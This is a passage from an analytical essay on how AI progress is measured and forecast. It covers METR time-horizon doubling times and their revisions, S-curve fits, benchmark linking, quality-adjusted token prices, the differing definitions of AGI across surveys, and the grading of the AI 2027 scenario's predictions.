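| Period | Old suite (days) | New suite (days) | Doublings a year | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
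| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 4.1 | 17 times |

The brackets show METR's 95% intervals where the table gives them. The periods overlap, so the three rows aren't separate measurements. All three include the models released since 2024, and the rate since 2019 averages the recent rate with the slower rate of earlier years.

The same models had different estimated horizons on the two suites. From the old suite to the new one, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version on the old suite but only 3% longer on the new one, so nearly all the apparent progress during 2023 disappeared and later progress looked faster.

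METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the estimand's population has changed and the new trend describes a slightly different quantity. The new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old interval, but METR cautions that this is only weak reassurance, because the interval accounts for the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks.

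METR also moved to new evaluation software. On the old tasks, this lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes, so the ratio between them roughly doubled. This was the largest shift for any pair of the five models tested. Opus 4.5's horizon fell slightly, and on the new tasks the three models compared scored almost the same with either software. METR attributes only a small part of the overall revision to the software change.

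### Errors at the recent end

These doubling times predate METR's March 2026 correction. METR had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, making the trend steeper. Later figures suggest the effect on the longer trends was modest. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to April 2026, reports METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

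Other doubts about the horizons also mostly concern the newest models. METR found that noise in the human times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, and that leaving out public tasks usually changed those horizons by only 5% to 10%. Both effects were large for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column below shows how the five-model example would change if its last model's horizon were overstated by as much.

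| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change in doublings | Doubling time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min | None | 4.0 months |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | −0.65 | 4.4 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.74 | 4.4 months |
| Both adjustments | 5 h 20 min | −1.17 | 4.7 months |

METR is very unsure of its noise adjustment, which adds more noise to the human times, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates back to no noise. A simpler check treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%, and those of older models by less.

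A single new model provides little evidence about which doubling time is right. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, six months of growth would give a horizon of about 6.8 hours at METR's slowest doubling time and 14.8 hours at its fastest. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours. An interval of a factor of two either way, which METR describes as common, would run from 6 to 24 hours and include both projections.

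In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper. That implies a doubling time of about three and a half months, but with only two points, an error in either one directly affects the estimate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for a general audience, treats the difference between 12 and 16 hours in the latest horizon as unimportant, which is right for a slope measured over several years. Over one year, that difference of 0.4 doublings is large enough to matter to the slope.

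### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data to December 2025 and estimates that the best score on the ECI grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. Ho and colleagues report that their method can detect rapid accelerations in AI progress.

To test for a break, an analyst compares the fit of one straight line with that of two lines that meet at some date. If she already had a reason to pick April 2024, this is an ordinary comparison of two slopes. If she tries many dates and keeps the best, she is more likely to find a break by chance, and her test has to account for all the dates she tried. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same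 data, so the real risk would be between 5% and 40%.

A significant break shows that the index didn't follow one straight line. It doesn't show what caused the change, or even that ability sped up, for the reasons Lewis gave about the index's spacing and the design of newer benchmarks.

METR's data give Epoch some support, because time horizons come mostly from different tests and also seem to have grown faster from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, notes that METR first suggested this speed-up on the basis of only six data points. The new test suite strengthened the case, and the post estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year. But it predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly.

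METR found that Anthropic's version of the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. This can't confirm the April 2024 break because it concerns a different one, but readers could easily confuse the two claims, since both can be summarized as "progress has nearly doubled in speed."

### An exponential or the first part of an S-curve

A slowdown is as hard to identify as a speed-up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data are also compatible with a coming plateau. They took 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted an S-shaped curve to their horizons:

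h(d) = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The estimated inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, was 6 June 2025. METR's original paper had fitted such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

The S-curve fitted better, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or a typical error of about 5 minutes rather than 18. But the comparison favours the S-curve in two ways. The S-curve has three parameters instead of two, and Ge and colleagues chose them to minimize squared errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimizes squared errors in the logarithm. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to recent models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about ten times as much to the total as a prediction of twice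 GPT-4's 5.4 minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that all their comparisons are in-sample, meaning they judged each curve on the same models they used to fit it. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

Later models are strong evidence against this particular curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's old suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on the new suite. Even the lowest of METR's adjusted estimates for it, which combines private tasks, a noise correction and a different success curve, is 5 hours and 9 minutes. Recent models have longer horizons on the new suite than on the old one, but the difference is too small to explain how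 far Opus 4.6 exceeds a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

This doesn't rule out S-curves in general, because an analyst can refit the curve with a higher ceiling. On an S-curve with ceiling γ, the growth rate at horizon h is the initial rate times (1 − h/γ), so growth has slowed by 10% when the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling. In the five-model example, that is a drop from 3 to 2.7 doublings a year, or about one standard error. An analyst can therefore reject a ceiling just above the current record long before they can detect one ten times higher.

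Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, which separates progress into two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning are each modeled as an S-curve over time, with the reasoning term set to zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning took over as the source of growth when base models began to level off, so exponential growth will continue only if another breakthrough follows.

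Their mathematical result supports part of this explanation. They prove that a product of several S-curves, with inflection points spaced evenly in time, grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops. But in that simplified version, growth measured in doublings a year always slows, so it can't produce the speed-up in 2024 that METR and Epoch report. The fitted model can produce it because reasoning enters partway through.

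Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this second model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026 and then diverge. They note that METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The plot therefore stopped just before it could have helped to choose between the two models. METR's November update, which used longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against an immediate plateau, but a few months of data are too little to show much about a gradual one.

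### Joining an old test to a new one

Long trends usually combine results from more than one test, because AI systems outgrow the old ones. Linking puts scores from two versions on one scale by using systems that took both. On a logarithmic scale, a simple link is

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon) + error

If β is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, and the growth rate is the same on both versions. If β is 1.2, one doubling on the old version becomes 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the same models appear to progress 20% faster.

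Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated this link for METR's two suites from seven systems with results on both. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275.

The estimate agrees well with METR's revisions. Dividing the old doubling time since 2023 by 1.206 gives 137 days, compared with the 131 that METR found on the new suite. The same calculation for the period since 2024 gives 90 days, compared with METR's 89.

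But the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. It joined their old horizons directly to the new horizons for later models. This raises the apparent acceleration: the rate since 2024 is 1.8 times the rate since 2019 on the old suite alone, and 2.2 times in the joined series. If Costa's slope also applied to the three earliest models, the doubling time since 2019 would be about 162 days and the ratio would return to 1.8. Nobody can check that assumption with the seven systems, because the weakest has a horizon of several minutes, while GPT-2's is a few seconds at most.

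The link also depends heavily on two old models, both versions of GPT-4. METR's January table has seven models with horizons on both suites, and the same calculation on those figures gives a slope of 1.26. Without the two GPT-4 models, the slope is 1.03, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. The remaining five models all date from 2025, so the change of suite may have mattered little for growth within that year, although five models can't establish this. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't reveal the dependence on GPT-4, because when one version is dropped, the other keeps the slope from changing much.

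Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of systems, so halving it takes four times as many. Testing more systems at the extremes of the old scale would reduce the number needed.

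Costa used ordinary least squares, which treats the old horizons as exact. Noise in them would normally make the slope too low. But the two suites share many tasks, so a model that was lucky on one was probably lucky on the other, which pushes the slope back towards 1. The net effect isn't clear, and Costa recommends a method that allows for errors in both the old and new horizons.

Linking also requires a choice of scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which is harder, has more answer options and requires more reasoning. The slope was 0.98 with scores in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms. Depending on the scale, an analyst could conclude that the two tests differ only by a constant shift or that progress is nearly twice as fast on the new one. Costa treats this example as a stress test because the two benchmarks don't measure quite the same thing.

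### Prices that rise or fall with the window

The slope at fixed cost needs prices as well as scores, which adds further choices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied how quickly the price of using AI models has fallen after allowing for quality. A matched-model index follows the price of each existing model. If a developer launches a better model at the old price, this index records no change, although customers now get more for their money. Zhu therefore fits

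log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

where β is how much more customers pay for a more capable model, and δ(month) tracks the price at constant capability. The capability scale combines scores on 64 benchmarks, much as the ECI does. Because β changes over time, Zhu refits the equation in a rolling window of 13 months and joins the monthly changes.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The matched-model index fell by only 0.07, or 7%. The first version of the paper gave a faster fall of 0.73 because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The median change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August, but the change of source appeared as a fall in price and raised the estimated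 yearly rate by more than 40%.

The corrected rate is also sensitive to its starting point. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half the total fall, and starting one month later lowers the yearly rate to 0.43. The index did not fall over the last seven months.

Zhu then removed six benchmarks whose results varied suspiciously between generations of models, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them did. The yearly fall in price slowed by between 0.40 and 0.51 under two treatments of measurement error. Under the treatment Zhu had specified in advance, it slowed by 0.17, and the interval included zero. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the mechanism applies to any slope on a capability index, including Epoch's, because a slope depends on the distances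 between models, which can change even when the ranking is stable.

Buyers usually care more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token, and reasoning models use many tokens per task. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that the price per task had stopped falling. Zhu has withdrawn that result, and the revised figures show why:

| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in log price per task | 95% interval |
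|---|---|---|---|
| One equation for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The quality-adjusted price per task more than doubles each year with 7-month windows but falls by 38% a year with 13-month windows. A window produces its first monthly change only once it is full, so the 13-month estimate also covers fewer months. The quality-adjusted price rises faster than the matched-model index with 7-month windows and falls faster with 13-month windows, but every interval includes zero.

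The data needed to answer this question don't exist, so more careful statistics won't settle it. The source of the token counts measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. About two-thirds of the observations rely on a later measurement, so the data can't show whether the number of tokens a model used per task changed. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't test that estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some level of performance. Finding out whether the price of a completed task is rising or falling would require measuring token use every month.

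## Can a forecast of AI progress be checked?

Extending a trend line to a date produces a forecast, but other people can check it only if the forecaster has said what would count as a miss. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Elon Musk's claim about 2025 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." It rates the claim mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. A supporter could point to exams that models pass, and a critic to simple jobs that they fail. The word "probably" is also unclear, since it could mean 55% or 95%. Another forecaster gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 2025. That forecast is easy to score because it gives a number and a specific event, which did not happen.

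In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues write in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that a forecast is usually not worth much unless its target is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. They cite an early success in chess, which had an accepted rating scale and a champion to beat. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly extrapolated that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

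Even a fair-minded forecaster can misjudge whether his own prediction has failed. In *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), one forecaster revisits his prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of theorems, he decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than he had assumed.

### Every task or every occupation

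Expert surveys can produce very different forecasts from questions that sound alike. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

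An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap must come largely from how researchers respond to the wording. The same survey a year earlier gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so a journalist could report that the expected date had become 13 years earlier or 48 years earlier, depending on the question chosen.

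Comparisons between forecasters often mix such targets. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of one well-known set of predictions, lists several sources' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It warns that the sources' definitions vary, but still concludes that expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. However, 2033 is its date for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, while its date for AI researchers is 2040 (Grace and colleagues reported 2047). Some of the fall may therefore come from switching to different people who answered a different question.

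### What counts as AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI differs in several ways from those in two long-running Metaculus questions:

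| | LEAP panel | Metaculus, "general AI" | Metaculus, "weakly general AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on set knowledge and coding tests, and assemble a model car | Pass a Turing test, a language test and a school maths test, and learn one video game |
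| Physical work | Excluded | Included | Excluded |
| Cost limit | Five times the cost of human labour | None | None |
| Median date | 2050 for experts, if it happens before 2100 | October 2032 | August 2028 |

As of July 2026, the forecast dates for the two Metaculus questions are four years apart, although both questions have "general AI" in their titles. A system that does office work very well but can't control a robot could meet the panel's definition and fail the harder Metaculus one. A system that assembles the car and passes the tests but does badly in a few occupations could meet the harder Metaculus definition and fail the panel's.

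The panel's date is also conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by 2039, 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises steadily over that period. This is approximate, because medians of separate answers needn't multiply exactly.

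A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard for each task but doesn't require success in every occupation.

Letting panelists decide the outcome by vote makes a vague question easier to settle but also changes the question. An earlier LEAP survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. Someone certain that 60% would choose "moderate" and 40% "slow" should answer 60% for "moderate", even though she is sure it will win. Her answer is a forecast of the vote share, not the probability of that scenario. After critics pointed out the confusion between the two, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

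### A month of software work

Claims about how much work AI can do have a similar gap. Suppose a forecaster says that AI will soon be able to do "a month of software work". A year of 2,000 working hours has about 167 per month. If the time horizon starts at h hours and doubles every D months, it reaches 167 hours after

D × log₂(167/h) months

In March 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings from 16 hours and 5.8 from 3.1 hours. The table combines these with three doubling times estimated from different periods and methods. The last row starts from the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's success rates on its internal research tasks.

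| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | 4 months | May 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | 196 days | January 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | 4 months | Early 2028 |
| 2.2 hours at 50% success on OpenAI's tasks, October 2026 | 4 months | November 2028 |

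These dates show how the choices affect the result and are not predictions. The 16-hour horizon was a lower bound because it was at the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the first three rows would be one doubling time earlier. The last row also assumes that horizons on OpenAI's research tasks grow as fast as horizons on METR's tasks, which Naam disputes.

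"A month" could also mean a calendar month of non-stop work, which is about 730 hours. Starting from a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, AI would reach that level in January 2028 instead of May 2027. A forecaster who never chose between these readings could claim success in 2027 if METR reported a 50% horizon of 167 hours. If it didn't, she could say she had meant 80% reliability or real projects, and that it was too early to tell.

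### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project included many numbers so that people could check it, but the date in the title has had more than one meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely year, not his median. It suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Someone whose median was 2027 would have seen about a 50% chance of the year passing without superintelligence, while someone who saw a 20% chance of progress that fast would have put it at 80%.

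In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%, or 58% to 66% depending on how they average the categories. The individual predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

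The main reason is that seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that those seven each have a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread over four categories, each have a pace of 0.5. The average prediction then has a pace of 0.73, but the average category has a pace of 0.6. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much there will be. That is reasonable, but a critic could reasonably weight the predictions differently, and the percentage has no fixed meaning without the weights.

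The individual results were mixed:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Pace of METR's 80% horizon, against a central trajectory from the April 2025 model | 1 | 1.04 |
| Pace of METR's 80% horizon, against the trajectory on the original graph | 1 | 0.66 |

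The last two rows compare the same measurements with two versions of the forecast, because the original graph contained an error and did not match the model. Measured time horizons were slightly ahead of what the model implied (1.04) but well behind what the graph showed readers (0.66). The 0.66 figure is useful for checking the public forecast, and the 1.04 figure for deciding whether to trust the model.

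A revised starting point can also lower a forecast's grade. *AI 2027* included estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. The authors later decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high, partly because METR's study of AI-assisted programmers had not yet come out. Suppose a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.4, but it rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase is as large as she predicted, but comparing the new level with her old starting point shows no progress. One author explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that their pace for uplift, 17%, was low mostly for this reason, and that he hadn't been sure how best to handle it.

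In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, again depending on the metrics and the averaging. The update had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where reality had been far behind the forecast, so not all of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also doubted their measure of how much the public cares about AI, which had produced their largest error. In the comments, one of them suggested leaving it out because public attention is relevant to whether the scenario was accurate but not to how fast AI is improving. The scenario's accuracy and the rate of AI progress are separate estimands, so a single percentage can't measure both.

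The differences matter because the authors use the pace to forecast. They calculate that AI would reach the "Automated Coder" milestone in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo puts it in early 2028 at 60%. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so the authors have to estimate the date from proxies such as time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Changing the assumed relationship between a proxy and the milestone changes the date, even if the proxy's trend stays the same. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

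The August update also corrected an ambiguity in the forecasts. It had been unclear whether they predicted when milestones would happen or when they would happen if nobody deliberately slowed development. They now predict the second. In clinical trial terms, a slowdown is an intercurrent event, and the forecasts use a hypothetical strategy to handle it. Forecasts of this kind may be more informative for people deciding whether to slow AI down, but if a slowdown occurs, nobody will observe the dates they refer to.

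### The panel's forecast for the end of 2026

LEAP's panelists also forecast a published number, the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the slowest of METR's long-run estimates.

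On 8 May, METR added Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. It had passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the experts' and superforecasters' medians less than three weeks after the survey opened, with more than seven months left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few panelists may have known this when they answered. The result suggests that most panelists expected too little progress, but it is only one model's result, and even a well-calibrated median forecast should be too low half the time.

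The experts' longer forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030, it would double only 1.2 times in four years.

A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute would need to score panelists individually to find out whether some understand AI progress better than others.

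### When the test runs out before the deadline

METR has changed its task suite, so forecasts about "METR's time horizon" need a rule for which version counts. The newest models have also reached the limit of what the suite can measure, so forecasts need a second rule for results above that limit.

Cancelling every question that the test can't resolve penalises forecasters who correctly expected fast progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance on each of 100 questions that a horizon will pass 40 hours, and a sceptic gives 20%. The forecaster's odds are right, and the horizon passes 40 hours in 70 cases. If the test suite can't measure anything above 16 hours, the organisers cancel those 70 questions and score only the 30 where progress was slow. The sceptic then gets the better Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

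| Average Brier score (lower is better) | All 100 questions | The 30 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who says 70% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Sceptic who says 20% | 0.46 | 0.04 |

Counting the 70 unmeasured cases as "no" would also favour the sceptic. A better rule accepts a lower bound when it is high enough to answer the question, and uses a second method when it isn't. For example, "at least 16 hours" shows that a model passed 10 hours.

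Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still have very different timelines, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability (the construct-validity objection). Even correctly measured scores can't show which of them is right, so they would have to forecast something they disagree about, such as how many programmers a company will employ.

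### Twice as fast because of AI

Anthropic's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Checking whether this has happened requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI. Whether AI's contribution amounts to a doubling depends on what the 80% means.

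Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. Without AI, more staff and computing power would have raised the rate to 18, so AI accounts for 12 of the 15 extra points, or 80%. Comparing today's rate with the rate without AI gives 30/18, or 1.67. Adding AI's 12 points to the old rate gives 27/15, or 1.8. Attributing 80% of the change to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. All three results are below two, although progress has doubled. If progress had tripled, all three methods would give more than two, so METR's range includes values on both sides of the threshold of two.

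Lifland and colleagues get 1.7 and conclude that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, they had estimated that real progress was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. New evidence explains some of the difference, but the earlier figure averaged several metrics and the later one uses only one, so the two don't measure the same thing.

Direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work vary widely. METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a later METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4, which Lifland and colleagues think is probably too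 high. Even a correct figure for coding would not apply to research as a whole, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.6.

Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning some projects to work without the newest AI tools for a few months. That would be expensive and would miss AI's company-wide benefits, such as improvements to shared software. A stated threshold still has an advantage over a vague one, because critics can argue about the missing counterfactual instead of what "acceleration" means.

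### Seven systems and one main source

Costa, who estimated the link between METR's two suites, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. He assembled records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. The records included training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, for 43 systems, a METR 50% horizon for 26, and both for only seven.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
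|---|---|---|
| Total | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Open-weight systems are models that anyone can download. Gaps in what companies disclose matter for any forecast that ties progress to computing power. If companies started spending less on training, an analyst would want to estimate how much more slowly horizons would double, but she would have only seven systems to work from. Those seven aren't a random sample, because they depend on which companies disclosed enough information and when.

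Of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa measures this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. The index is 0.542, of which METR's share contributes 0.536. Its inverse is 1.85, the equivalent number of equally large sources, so the record is slightly more concentrated than one split evenly between two sources. A flaw in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52 measurements in the same direction. Costa doesn't blame METR for this and notes that its documentation made the audit possible. He wants other organisations to run overlapping programmes.

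Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the 62 systems for the analysis he had planned. The percentages describe his record, not AI evaluation as a whole. A record with more benchmark results from Epoch or Hugging Face would give METR a smaller share. His choice of systems is less likely to explain why so few have both a compute figure and a time horizon, because developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute.

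Costa proposes that anyone who publishes a dated forecast should report at least six things:

1. The target, population and estimand.
2. The benchmark and its version, any changes to its items, and the link between versions.
3. The exact model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget.
4. The systems for which both the predictor and the outcome are known, and how the analysis handles missing data.
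5. Where the measurements came from, how far the sources depend on one another, and any independent replications.
6. A backtest fixed in advance, which applies the method to past data and scores it with a proper scoring rule or by how often its intervals contain the result.

The fourth item often requires information that only AI companies have, so outside forecasters may have to say they don't know. The last option in the sixth item is easy to exploit. Someone could get exactly 80% coverage on ten questions by giving eight intervals so wide that they are sure to contain the answer and two that are sure to miss it, which is a reason to prefer a scoring rule.

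### Making a vague forecast scorable

Suppose someone writes, "AI will be able to do a month of software work by the end of 2027." One way to make this checkable, with invented details, is as follows:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2027, an AI system on public sale will complete at least 20 of 40 software projects, with one attempt at each. Probability: 30%. |
| Projects | A random sample of finished contracts that took skilled engineers new to the code 130 to 210 hours each |
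| Conditions | The developer's recommended scaffold, no human help, and a cost no higher than the engineer's fee |
| Scoring | Two engineers who don't know who did the work decide whether it meets the contract, and a third settles disagreements. Cheating counts as failure. |
| Slowdowns | The forecast stands even if companies or governments delay releases. |
| Fallback | If nobody has run the projects by 31 March 2028, METR's latest 50% horizon for systems on sale by the deadline decides, and 167 hours or more means yes. If METR's tasks are too short to tell, five engineers named in advance vote on the available evidence. |

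The claim is about a system's result on 40 projects, not its true success rate. A system with a true rate of 60% would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass about 13% of the time. The forecaster can account for this chance variation in her 30% forecast. The fallback method always produces an answer, so the question can still be resolved if progress is fast. But the fallback changes the estimand, because METR's tasks are tidier than contracts, so anyone reporting the outcome should say which method decided it.

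The remaining choice is how to score the 30%. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. The Brier score is proper. If she believes the probability is q but states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

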